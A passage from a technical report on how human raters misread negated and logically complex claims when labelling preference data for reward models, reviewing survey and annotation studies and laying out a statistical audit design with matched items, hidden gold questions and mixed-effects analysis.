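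Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response time for a different purpose, which is to estimate how strongly a rater prefers one response. People often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Since individual speed and the complexity of the text also affect response times, ResponseRank compares times only within similar groups, such as labels from the same rater. It ranks the labels in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones a larger gap in score. If $s_i$ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one for the $i$-th fastest label, the model assigns the whole ranking of $k$ labels the probability

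$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

With a single label in the group, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. In tests with artificial data, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as many labels as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to reach the same performance. But the response times in those tests were simulated, and the test on language data used agreement between raters as the signal of strength.

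ResponseRank could make misreadings more harmful. A rater who overlooks the "not" in "ibuprofen is not safe" may reject that response within seconds as dangerous advice, while a rater who notices it may go back to check the other response. ResponseRank would then treat the quick misreading as a strong preference and push the scores further in the wrong direction. Comparing only labels from the same rater would not prevent this, because one person can misread a sentence quickly and puzzle over another slowly. This is an extrapolation, since none of the simulations included misread text. A developer could test it by checking whether the fastest labels on negated claims are wrong more often than the slower ones.

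## Errors recorded in surveys and annotation projects

Survey respondents work more like raters than laboratory participants do, because they answer many items in a row, mostly at their own pace. On average, they answer about 20% of reversed items in the wrong direction, and a double negative in one opinion poll seems to have reversed at least a quarter of the answers. Crowd workers who answered questions about negated passages were wrong only about 8% of the time, but that figure excludes the questions that caused the most disagreement. None of the studies covered here compares preference-label errors on negated claims with those on affirmative claims.

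### Reversed survey items

Questionnaires often measure an attitude with several statements, some of them worded in the opposite direction. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (Steinmann, 2024) gives an example from TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science teaching. Fourth-graders responded to both "I usually do well in mathematics" and "Mathematics is harder for me than for many of my classmates". A pupil who agrees or disagrees with both has probably answered one of them in the wrong direction, an error survey researchers call misresponse.

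Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed Likert items*, found that misresponse averaged about 20% across four experiments and a study of published data. The pattern of answers and response times fit the constituent comparison model, Carpenter and Just's model of sentence verification, which counts the mental steps people need to compare a statement with what they believe. Neither inattention nor a habit of agreeing with everything could explain the pattern. The laboratory account of negation therefore seems to apply to questionnaires too.

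The 20% is not an error rate for the word "not", because some reversed items, such as "Mathematics is harder for me", contain no negation, and some people mean both of their answers. *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* points out that a person of average height can reasonably deny being tall and also deny being short. Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues note in *Cognitive Processes in Answering Contrastive Survey Questions* that people are more likely to reject "This policy is bad" than to accept "This policy is good". Someone with a lukewarm opinion could reject both statements without misreading either.

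Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, set out to separate negation from reversal by comparing four versions of an item. Baumgartner's slides of the same title give an example about extraversion: "talkative", "not talkative", "quiet" and "not quiet". "Quiet" is reversed but has no negation, while "not quiet" has a negation but is not reversed. The loading in the table measures how closely answers to an item follow a person's extraversion, so misreading should lower it.

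| Item | Contains "not" | Reversed | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | No | No | 1.17 |
| Not talkative | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |
| Quiet | No | Yes | 0.36 |
| Not quiet | Yes | No | 0.45 |

The average effect of adding "not" is

$$\frac{0.75 + 0.45}{2} - \frac{1.17 + 0.36}{2} \approx -0.17$$

with an interval from −0.58 to 0.24, so these data do not show that negation does any harm on average. Using the opposite word did more damage (−0.55, with an interval from −0.97 to −0.15). But "quiet" may have a low loading because plenty of sociable people are quiet, which has nothing to do with misreading. Adding "not" to "talkative" lowered the loading by 0.42, whereas adding it to "quiet" raised it slightly. Someone auditing preference data should therefore be wary of treating every "not" as equally risky.

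In most surveys, researchers can't tell which answers are wrong, because only the respondents know what they believe. *Controlling Acquiescence Response Bias by Item Reversals* avoided this problem by testing people on a text they had read. In the experiment, 150 business students read a description of a fictitious manager and then answered 20 items about the manager's behaviour. Some students had only positive items, some only negative ones and some a mixture. Accuracy differed significantly between the wordings, and according to the paper, negative items may reduce it. The students' task of checking statements against a text is fairly close to what a rater does.

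### Careless respondents and weak readers

Studies reviewed by Steinmann flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite items too similarly. Among fourth-graders in 2011, the figure was 2% in Sweden and 36% in Honduras. These are shares of respondents, whereas the 20% that Swain and colleagues reported is a share of answers, so the figures are not comparable.

Steinmann considers two explanations: respondents may be careless, or they may be trying but unable to cope with the wording. If they are careless, researchers can use reversed items to identify them and remove their answers. If the wording is the problem, the reversed items create the errors, and removing those respondents biases the sample against weaker readers. A developer who finds raters making mistakes on negated claims has the same choice between replacing the raters and rewriting the claims.

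Inconsistent respondents tend to do worse on reading and other tests, but this may be because careless pupils are careless on the tests too. Comparing age groups is more informative, because younger children read less well than adolescents but probably take a questionnaire more seriously. In the 38 countries that tested both grades in 2019, inconsistent answers were more common in grade 4 than in grade 8. Another study summarised by Steinmann measured both ability and personality. Poor reading comprehension was the strongest predictor of inconsistent answers, followed by low conscientiousness, so carelessness probably contributes too.

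Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters also recorded eye movements. According to Steinmann, some respondents looked longer at the negatively worded items and still answered inconsistently. The researchers conclude that difficulty may matter more, relative to inattention, than survey researchers have traditionally thought. Attention checks would miss these respondents because they are paying attention.

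Survey methodologists disagree about whether to keep reversed items. Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, recommend keeping them but using them cautiously, partly because they interrupt mechanical answering. Steinmann recommends positive wording only, especially for people with weak reading skills. Much of Steinmann's evidence comes from schoolchildren, so the country figures can't readily be applied to adult raters, but the evidence does suggest that an error rate measured on one vendor's workforce may not hold for another's.

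### Double negatives in opinion polls

In November 1992, the polling firm Roper asked Americans whether it seemed "possible" or "impossible" that "the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". People who were sure that it had happened had to answer "impossible", which forms a double negative with "never". According to JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994), 22% answered "possible". The result caused alarm because it implied that this many Americans were open to Holocaust denial.

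Roper repeated the survey in March 1994 and replaced the second option. It asked respondents whether it seemed possible that the extermination "never happened" or whether they felt certain "that it happened", and 1.1% chose "possible".

Gallup had by then run its own test, asking half of its sample Roper's original question and the other half a plainer one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll* describes the test, and JTA's *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994) gives the results.

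| Poll | Question | Doubts or denies | Does not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roper, 1992 | Possible or impossible that it never happened? | 22% | 65% | 12% |
| Roper, 1994 | Possible that it never happened, or certain that it happened? | 1.1% | 91% | 8% |
| Gallup, 1994 | Roper's 1992 wording | 33% | – | – |
| Gallup, 1994 | "Do you doubt the Holocaust actually happened or not?" | 9% | – | – |

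These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people answered in the wrong direction. Let $d$ be the true share of doubters, $o$ the share observed with the confusing question, and $f$ the share of people who give the opposite of the answer they intend. Then

$$o = d(1-f) + (1-d)f, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{o-d}{1-2d}$$

Roper's two polls give $f \approx 25\%$ when unsure respondents are excluded, and Gallup's two half-samples give about 29%. The 19% calculated earlier for an ordinary double negative now looks a little low.

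These estimates are uncertain. Roper's polls were 16 months apart, and *Schindler's List* and two Holocaust museums opened in between. Gallup's comparison removes the time gap, but "possible" and "doubt" measure different things, because a person with no doubts might still hesitate to call anything impossible. Roper's original wording also produced far lower figures in Britain, France and Germany, where only 5% to 8% gave answers suggesting that the Holocaust may not have happened. Even if all of them had misread the question, the error rate would be about 8% at most. Translation could explain the result in France and Germany but not in Britain, so the 25% to 29% estimate may not apply to other populations, even for the same sentence.

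Roper did not spot the problem before publication because the answers were consistent with those to the other 16 questions. A labelling team that checks only whether its totals look reasonable could miss a misread claim in the same way.

Gallup made a similar mistake in March 2006, when the prospect of a Dubai company running American ports was in the news. Mystery Pollster's *The Perils of Double Negatives* (2006) reports that the firm then tested two wordings on random halves of one sample. In one half, 38% favoured a bill to "prevent any foreign-owned company from owning cargo operations" at US seaports and 58% opposed it. In the other half, 68% favoured a bill to "allow only U.S. companies" to own those operations and 25% opposed it.

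The formula above implies that 73% of people answered in reverse, which is hard to believe. Errors by the bill's supporters alone fit better. If its opponents all answered correctly, about 46% of supporters must have said "oppose" when they heard the first version. Gallup's David Moore suggested that some listeners caught "foreign-owned companies" but missed "prevent", and meant that they opposed the companies. The rater in the ibuprofen example makes the same kind of mistake by reacting to "ibuprofen" and "safe".

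Part of the gap may come from framing, since "allow only U.S. companies" sounds patriotic and "prevent" sounds restrictive. The respondents also heard the question by telephone, while raters can reread. Still, neither version contains the word "not", so an auditor looking for risky claims should also search for verbs such as "prevent", "prohibit" and "avoid".

### Crowd workers reading negated passages

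In *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) measured accuracy on text about as long as an AI response. They built the dataset, CondaQA, to test AI models. Crowd workers chose Wikipedia passages of roughly 130 words that contained a negation and wrote three new versions of each. The first paraphrased the negated statement, for instance by changing "uncommon" to "rare". The second changed the scope of the negation. For example, a worker rewrote a passage about a ban on both selling and transporting alcohol so that only selling it was illegal. The third removed the negation.

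The workers also wrote questions about what the negated statement implied, and nearly all of these had the answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". Five other people then answered each question in the test set. Ravichander and colleagues compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other four and found an accuracy of 91.94%, or an error rate of about 8%.

That figure is flattering, because they had kept most questions only if at least four of the five people agreed. Under this rule, no more than one answer in five can count as wrong. They discarded 1,160 test questions and kept 7,240. In a discarded question, at most three of the five people could have given the same answer, so at least 40% of the answers differed from the most common one. Putting these questions back raises the error rate to at least

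$$\frac{7240 \times 0.081 + 1160 \times 0.4}{8400} \approx 12\%$$

Some of the discarded questions were no doubt ambiguous, and disagreeing about those isn't an error. But the answer key is mostly a majority vote, so a misreading that four people shared would count as correct.

The dataset also measures consistency, meaning the share of questions that people answered correctly for every version of the passage. For all four versions together, it was 81.58%. If people made errors at random, 8% of the time on each version, it would be only about 71%, so the errors must cluster on certain questions or people. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since the consistency figure leaves out any question that lost a version in the filtering.)

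| Versions that people had to get right | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 93.65% |
| Original and version without the negation | 88.22% |
| Original and version with a different scope | 86.49% |
| All four | 81.58% |

People did worst when the scope of the negation changed. A paraphrase should leave the answer the same, but removing the negation changed the answer to 78% of questions, and altering its scope changed 71%. Someone who read the edited passage carelessly, or relied on memory of the original, would therefore do well on paraphrases and badly on the other two kinds of edit. The same workers seem to have answered questions on all the versions in one batch, which may have encouraged that shortcut. Seeing the versions together could also have helped them by making the negation stand out, but preference raters don't see such a set.

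The published accuracy combines results for passages with and without the negation, so it doesn't show how many errors are due to negation. The questions are also about implications, so a person can read every word correctly and still answer wrong. For example, one asks whether Disraeli, who disliked anything commonplace, would have been flattered by a biography about his middle-class upbringing.

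### Rechecked labels in language-inference datasets

In a language-inference dataset, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues cite an analysis of three such datasets that found them unsuitable even for studying how AI models handle negation, although annotators' errors on negated and quantified sentences should be easy to count in them.

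In VariErr, a 2024 project that relabelled part of one inference dataset, annotators explained each of their labels and later judged whether the explanations were valid. This helps to distinguish a mistake from a legitimate difference in reading. The project did not aim to compare negated items with affirmative ones, but applying the same procedure to matched items could provide that missing comparison. It would also identify some of the ambiguous sentences that a majority vote treats as errors.

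### Factual errors in ratings of AI responses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how much factual errors affect people's overall judgement of responses. One group of crowd workers scored AI outputs from 1 to 5 for quality, by their own standards. Another group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. Across 900 outputs, factual errors lowered the overall score, but much less than refusals to answer did.

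If raters care little about accuracy, misreading a claim will reverse fewer labels than one would expect from the laboratory error rates. Reading it correctly will also improve the labels less, because a rater may notice a false statement about a drug and still prefer the response that contains it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either cautiously or assertively. They compared the crowd workers' error marks with their own careful annotation of 300 outputs for each type of error. The crowd workers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive text. More assertive outputs also received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although good responses may just sound more assertive.

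Raters also let a bad overall impression affect their judgement of the facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response from a different prompt. Crowd workers scored it lower than the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, even though their instructions told them to judge facts without regard to the prompt. Asking raters about accuracy separately therefore doesn't guarantee that they judge the claim on its own.

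These are early results from 2023 models, and the researchers used their own annotations as the reference for identifying rater errors. None of the later work below repeats the assertiveness test. Hosking and colleagues also did not vary negation. People's trust in assertive text might extend to a blunt denial such as "That is not dangerous", but this is an extrapolation from results about tone.

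### Later checks of preference data

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examines part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic and identifies six reasons for unreliable labels. One is plain mislabelling. In the paper's example, a user who already likes the idea of board games asks for other date ideas. The original rater preferred a response that only talked about board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. The other five reasons are subjective questions, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, pairs in which both responses are harmful, and pairs in which both are misinformed or irrelevant.

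Yeh and colleagues attributed 28% of the disagreements among their own annotators to subjectivity, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds. If the categories don't overlap, that leaves about 6% for everything else, including mislabelling. These figures could undercount misreadings, because a rater who missed a "not" can look like someone with unusual criteria, and a misreading that every annotator shares produces no disagreement.

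Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. Two people labelled each pair, with "no preference" as an option, and they agreed 59% of the time. The same people also scored each response separately, and the preference implied by their scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. Pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format mostly did not in the other. Any comparison of negated and affirmative claims would therefore have to use the same format for both, because a change of format could hide a difference between them.

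Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, came closer to testing the effect of wording. They looked for pairs of prompts with the same meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a user's prompt is from 0 to 100. On 16.7% of these pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. For other pairs, the researchers decided in advance which prompt was more harmful, and in 7.9% of ratings the less harmful prompt was scored more than 15 points higher.

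Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence of systematic bias towards leniency. However, the measure itself may create some of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

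The annotators behind the 18.6% figure rated single prompts rather than choosing between responses, so it is not a flip rate in the sense used for preference labels. Without an answer key, nobody can say whether the verdict was right before or after the filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their rewordings varied in vocabulary and detail, and they did not isolate the effect of adding or removing a negation.

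### The missing comparison

A direct measurement would need claims that differ only in whether they are negated, an answer key independent of the raters' votes, and raters who choose between whole AI responses. Each study in the table lacks at least one of these.

| Study | Varies negative wording | Independent answer key | Uses AI responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlling Acquiescence Response Bias by Item Reversals* | Yes | Yes | No |
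| Ravichander and colleagues | Yes | Mostly majority vote | No |
| Hosking and colleagues | No | The researchers' own annotation | Yes, scored from 1 to 5 |
| Yeh and colleagues | No | New annotators' judgement | Yes, in pairs |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | No | No | Yes, in pairs |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | No, other rewordings | No | Mostly prompts |

PreferRead tests the right task but has no correct labels to check raters against, and agreement between raters is a poor measure of their errors. Suppose two raters agree on 62% of pairs with affirmative claims, the overall rate in PreferRead, and that on negated claims misreading also reverses 8% of each rater's labels, independently of the other's. Their agreement on negated claims would then be about 58%, and a small dataset could not distinguish that drop from chance.

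## How to measure the errors in a preference dataset

A developer can measure rater errors on negated and logically complex claims by hiding test pairs in raters' ordinary work and checking the labels against an answer key fixed in advance. The test pairs should resemble claims that occur in the dataset, so the first step is to search the dataset for such claims. Each step uses an established technique, but none of the studies covered here has combined them to measure misreading in preference labels.

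### Find the claims

A negation detector is a model that marks the words expressing negation in a sentence. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, trained one on annotated text by Arthur Conan Doyle. It detects "not" and "never", prefixes and suffixes as in "impossible" and "careless", and verbs such as "deny" and "avoid". Its F1 score, which drops when a detector misses negations or flags other words by mistake, was 93.8 out of 100.

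Detectors do worse on unfamiliar text. In tests reported by *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training* (2022), the average score for finding negations was about 91 when training and test text came from the same collection and 70 when they came from different ones. An auditor should therefore read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged sentences. If a detector flags 25% of sentences, 90% of those flags are right, and 4% of the unflagged sentences contain a negation too, the true share is

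$$0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.04 = 25.5\%$$

and the detector has found 88% of the sentences it should have found.

A language model can do the flagging instead. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives a model a short rubric and five examples, including a request to summarise a paper without mentioning formulas. The rubric is for users' queries, and its list of negative words has no prefixes like "un-" or verbs like "prevent". People have made errors with both, so an auditor would need to add them.

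For quantifiers and conditionals, a word list is enough to start with: "few", "fewer than", "at most", "no", "some", "all but", "if", "unless". Simple searches can misfire, though, and how often depends on the text. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, searched research papers for the pattern "X, not Y". In papers from 2026, 94% of a sample of matches were genuine, but in papers from 2019 only 38% were. (The older text came from PDFs, which probably explains some of the difference.)

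### Count how often the negation matters

Hossain and colleagues ran their negation detector on eight datasets used to test language models and compared the results with ordinary English from reviews, conversations and books. They also read examples and called a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer.

| Text | Sentences with a negation | Negations that make no difference to the answer |
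|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 22.6–29.9% | – |
| CommonsenseQA: multiple-choice questions | 14.5% | 45.1% |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 16.0% | 63% |
| STS-B: how similar are two texts? | 7.1% | 95.6% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 8.1% | 97.4% |
| QNLI: does a text answer a question? | 8.7% | 97.7% |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense twice? | 8.2% | 100% |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 26.2% | 100% |
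| COPA: causes and effects | 0.8% | None in the sample |

If negations are as frequent as in ordinary English, a ten-sentence response has about a 94% chance of containing at least one, so a search for negation alone would flag almost the whole preference dataset. The auditor needs the share of pairs in which a negation decides the label, and can estimate it with the removal test. Two careful readers take a random sample of flagged pairs, delete each negation and judge whether the better response changes. If it changes in 12 of 400 pairs, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 5.2%.

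It is unclear whether AI responses contain more or less negation than human writing. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 43% less negation and 50% fewer quantifiers in GPT-4-Turbo's answers than in replies by Reddit users. But GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and the Reddit users were often telling their own stories.

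Newer models often state what something is not. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 real papers from 2019. The generated papers used "X, not Y" 1.23 times per 1,000 words, against 0.04 in the originals, and "rather than" 1.98 times, against 0.11. They also cite an industry study of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, including "does not", about 12 times as often as human writers. On web pages in general, Pew Research Center found that the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction has nearly tripled since 2023 but is still fairly rare. These figures cover only particular phrases in papers and articles, so a developer will have to count all negation in current chat responses in its own data.

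### Build matched items

Matched items, which differ only in negation, let an auditor attribute a difference in errors to the negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes how one team built such items from three language-inference datasets. They picked 500 sentence pairs from each dataset and made three new versions of each pair by adding a negation to the main verb of the first sentence, the second, or both. They then relabelled all 4,500 new pairs by hand.

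The relabelling was necessary because adding a negation doesn't always reverse the answer. A negation may also apply to only part of a sentence. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives the example "Not the first time that they pulled that off", which still implies that they pulled it off. Negating the main verb avoids most of these problems, so it is a good place to start an audit.

For preference data, the matched claims have to appear within realistic responses. For example, a user might paste in a summary of a travel insurance policy and ask whether it covers flood damage. The auditor prepares two summaries, one listing floods as covered and the other as excluded, and two versions of the response.

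| Claim in the response | Summary: floods covered | Summary: floods excluded |
|---|---|---|
| "The policy does cover flood damage" | True | False |
| "The policy does not cover flood damage" | False | True |

This crosses polarity with truth. The wording stays the same when the truth changes, because only the summary changes.

Raters then compare each version with a fixed alternative, which is the same response except that it tells the user to ask the insurer about floods. The response that makes the claim is better if the claim is true, because it answers the question, and the alternative is better if the claim is false. The rater's choice therefore indicates whether they accepted the claim. Comparing "does cover" directly with "does not cover" would be simpler, but every pair would then contain one true and one false claim, and a wrong label would not show whether the rater had rejected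 the true one or accepted the false one.

Some raters may prefer the cautious alternative whether a claim is negated or affirmative. Comparing the two kinds of claim largely removes the effect of this preference.

The third factor is the time limit. Raters can do some batches with the usual time target and others with a tighter one. The limit should apply to a whole batch, since timing only the test pairs would reveal which pairs are tests. Combining polarity, truth and time limit makes eight versions of each matched set, and each rater should see only one of them. The claim should also appear at the same point in the response in every version, because raters skip more words near the end.

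### Supply the facts and fix the key

Raters who don't know whether a policy covers floods may choose the wrong response without misreading anything. Putting a summary of the policy in the user's prompt solves this, and it looks natural because users often paste in documents. The summary should list "covered" and "excluded" items in a table and avoid the word "not". Otherwise raters may misread the summary instead of the response.

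Raters who are given the facts may check claims more carefully than usual, so the audit will probably understate how often they err in ordinary work.

A rater who makes a wrong choice may have misread the claim, skipped it, or cared more about tone. To tell these apart, the auditor can hide the responses after the rater has chosen and ask, "According to the response you saw, does the policy cover floods?", with "I don't know" as an option. A rater who gives the opposite of what the response stated has probably misread it, one who doesn't know has probably skipped it, and one who answers correctly chose for another reason. The auditor should ask these questions only on the last few test pairs because they reveal what the audit is about.

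A short program can produce the answer key from a table of facts. To check a claim about whether a policy covers floods, it looks up the policy in the table and reverses the result if the claim contains "not". To check "Fewer than half of the policies cover floods", it counts the policies that do and compares that number with half the total.

Having a language model write the answer key would be riskier. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a negation that should have changed the answer. The models changed it in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. They might do well at checking a claim against a table, which is an easier task, but a few lines of code are enough, so the risk is unnecessary.

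Some sentences have two legitimate readings, and the auditor should write down both before collecting any labels. "All the policies do not cover floods" can mean "none" or "not all". If three out of five policies cover floods, the readings conflict and the answer key has to accept either answer, so the item can't detect misreading. The auditor can keep the item usable by choosing facts on which the readings agree. The claim is true on both readings if none of the five policies covers floods, and false on both if all five do. The same approach works for "some".

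### Seed the items among normal work

Crowdsourcing researchers call test items with known answers gold or golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that the answers to these questions need to be certain and that the questions should have the same format as the rest of the work. They tested the second point with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some test items were ordinary-looking preference pairs, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". Mistakes on the ordinary-looking pairs better predicted which annotators were inaccurate on the remaining work.

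Liu and colleagues chose their golden questions by keeping the pairs on which a reward model's predictions were most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the human label for over 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. This is an easy way to catch careless raters, but it is unsuitable for an audit of misreading. A reward model trained on labels from people who misread a construction may confidently predict the wrong answer, and the audit would then mark the careful raters as mistaken.

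Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of golden questions should be the square root of the number of labels each worker provides, so a rater with 400 labels would get 20. It also warns that workers notice and flag the questions when a small pool repeats. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) cites a study in which spreading golden questions evenly produced the most precise work.

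In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, raters whose bonus depends on the golden questions reduce their effort towards the minimum needed to pass. An audit meant to measure raters' normal errors should therefore leave their pay unchanged. The write-up should state how the auditor selected the test items, how often they appeared and what score, if any, led to a rater's exclusion. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) includes all three among the details to report.

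### Work out the sample size

The auditor has to decide how many judgements to collect before starting. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. To compare error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is roughly

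$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For the laboratory rates of 12% on negated claims and 4% on affirmative ones,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1056 + 0.0384)}{0.08^2} \approx 177$$

Smaller differences need far more data.

| Difference to detect | Independent judgements |
|---|---|
| 12% against 4% (one "not") | 177 per condition |
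| 7.7% against 2.3% ("fewer than half" against "more than half") | 252 per condition |
| 7% against 4% (the low end of the laboratory range for negation) | 903 per condition |
| A tighter time limit raises errors on negated claims from 12% to 20% and leaves affirmative ones at 4% | 420 in each of four conditions |

Judgements in a real audit are not independent. Each rater judges several items and each item goes to several raters, so errors cluster on careless people and awkward sentences. If each rater makes $m$ judgements in a condition and each item receives $k$, the required number grows by the factor

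$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_{\text{rater}} + (k-1)\,\rho_{\text{item}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{rater}}$ is the correlation between errors by the same rater, and $\rho_{\text{item}}$ is the correlation between errors on the same item.

An audit could use 48 raters and 48 matched sets. Each rater gets 16 test pairs, 8 negated and 8 affirmative, so each set receives 8 judgements in each polarity. If the correlations are 0.05 for raters and 0.10 for items (guesses that a pilot study should replace), then $D = 1 + 7 \times 0.05 + 7 \times 0.10 = 2.05$. The audit needs $177 \times 2.05 \approx 363$ judgements of each polarity, and this design provides 384. The design is too small to test whether the time limit makes negation harder. That test would take about 150 raters and 150 sets with the same correlations.

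Hiring more raters cannot make up for having too few items. With ten items per condition and an item correlation of 0.10, even an unlimited number of raters would provide no more information than $10 / 0.10 = 100$ independent judgements.

The correction is probably too strict for matched items. Careless raters and difficult topics increase errors on both the affirmative and negated versions of an item, so much of the clustering cancels out when the auditor compares the two. The remaining clustering comes from differences in how much negation affects each rater and item.

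### Analyse the labels

A mixed-effects logistic regression estimates how each feature of an item changes the odds of an error, while allowing for differences between raters and between items. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong label,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N + \beta_2 F + \beta_3 T + \beta_4 NF + \beta_5 NT + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{item}}$$

$N$ is 1 for a negated claim, $F$ is 1 for a false claim, and $T$ is 1 under the tighter time limit; each is 0 otherwise. The terms $u$ and $v$ adjust for each rater and each matched set. $\beta_1$ is the effect of negation on true claims at the normal pace, $\beta_4$ is how much that effect differs for false claims, and $\beta_5$ is how much it differs under time pressure. The regression should also let the effect of negation vary between raters and between matched sets. Otherwise the result will look more certain than it is.

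An increase in the error rate from 4% to 12% multiplies the odds of an error by 3.3, which corresponds to a $\beta_1$ of about 1.19. The auditor should also report percentages, because an odds ratio can hide a practical difference. Suppose time pressure raises errors on affirmative claims from 4% to 8% and on negated claims from 12% to 22%. The odds ratio barely changes, from 3.3 to 3.2, and $\beta_5$ is close to zero, but the gap between the error rates grows from 8 percentage points to 14.

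This analysis requires a record of who produced each label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the preference datasets available for study often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters. A developer commissioning new labels should ask the vendor for anonymous rater codes.

Signal detection analysis answers a different question. Raters might make more errors on negated claims because they are worse at telling true ones from false ones, or because they tend to answer "false" whenever they see a "not". Let $H$ be the share of true claims that raters accept and $A$ the share of false claims that they accept. Then

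$$d' = z(H) - z(A), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(A)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.96) = 1.75$. Discrimination is $d'$, the same measure as in Bott and colleagues' deadline experiment. The lean is $c$, which is positive when raters tend to answer "false" and negative when they tend to answer "true".

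The invented figures below show two groups that both misjudge about 12% of negated claims.

| Claims | True ones rejected | False ones accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 4% | 4% | 3.50 | 0 |
| Negated, first group | 12% | 12% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Negated, second group | 24% | 0.3% | 3.45 | 1.02 |

Two groups of raters can have the same average error rate on negated claims for different reasons. The first group has trouble working out what the claims mean. The second tells true claims from false ones about as well as it does with affirmative claims, but is reluctant to accept a denial, so its labels would be biased against responses that contain correct warnings.

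With few items, a rater may accept every true claim or reject every false one, which makes $z$ infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. One regression can also give both measures if it predicts whether the rater accepted the claim instead of whether they made an error. The effect of negation then reflects the lean, and the interaction between negation and truth reflects discrimination.

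### How an audit goes wrong

Raters may work out which pairs are tests. Two nearly identical responses stand out if the responses in ordinary pairs differ throughout, so the auditor should add decoys that are just as similar but differ in something unrelated, such as a date. Raters may have spotted the tests if they spend longer on test pairs than on ordinary pairs of similar length, or if their errors on test pairs fall from week to week while the rest of their work stays the same.

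Repeated exposure can also change how people judge, even if they don't suspect a test. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, two annotators marked uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate, and one felt more sensitive to the phrase as the work went on. To check for this, the researchers later showed 40 early items from each batch again without telling the annotators. In the main set of 1,000 items, the two annotators gave repeated items the same label 76% and 84% of the time, and few of the changes involved the "annoying" label. An audit can also use hidden repeats, as long as it leaves the second answers out of the error rates.

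Negated items are often longer than affirmative ones, which may affect the result. Zamaraeva and colleagues found a large length effect when they tested four reward models on sentences with and without a "rather than" clause. All four preferred the version with the clause, but a clause of the same length that made no contrast produced 54% to 70% of the same gain. In a human audit, length is a likely cause of errors if raters also make more errors on longer affirmative items, or if the effect of negation shrinks once the regression includes word count. Adding a word that doesn't change the meaning of the affirmative item, as in "does cover", keeps the lengths close.

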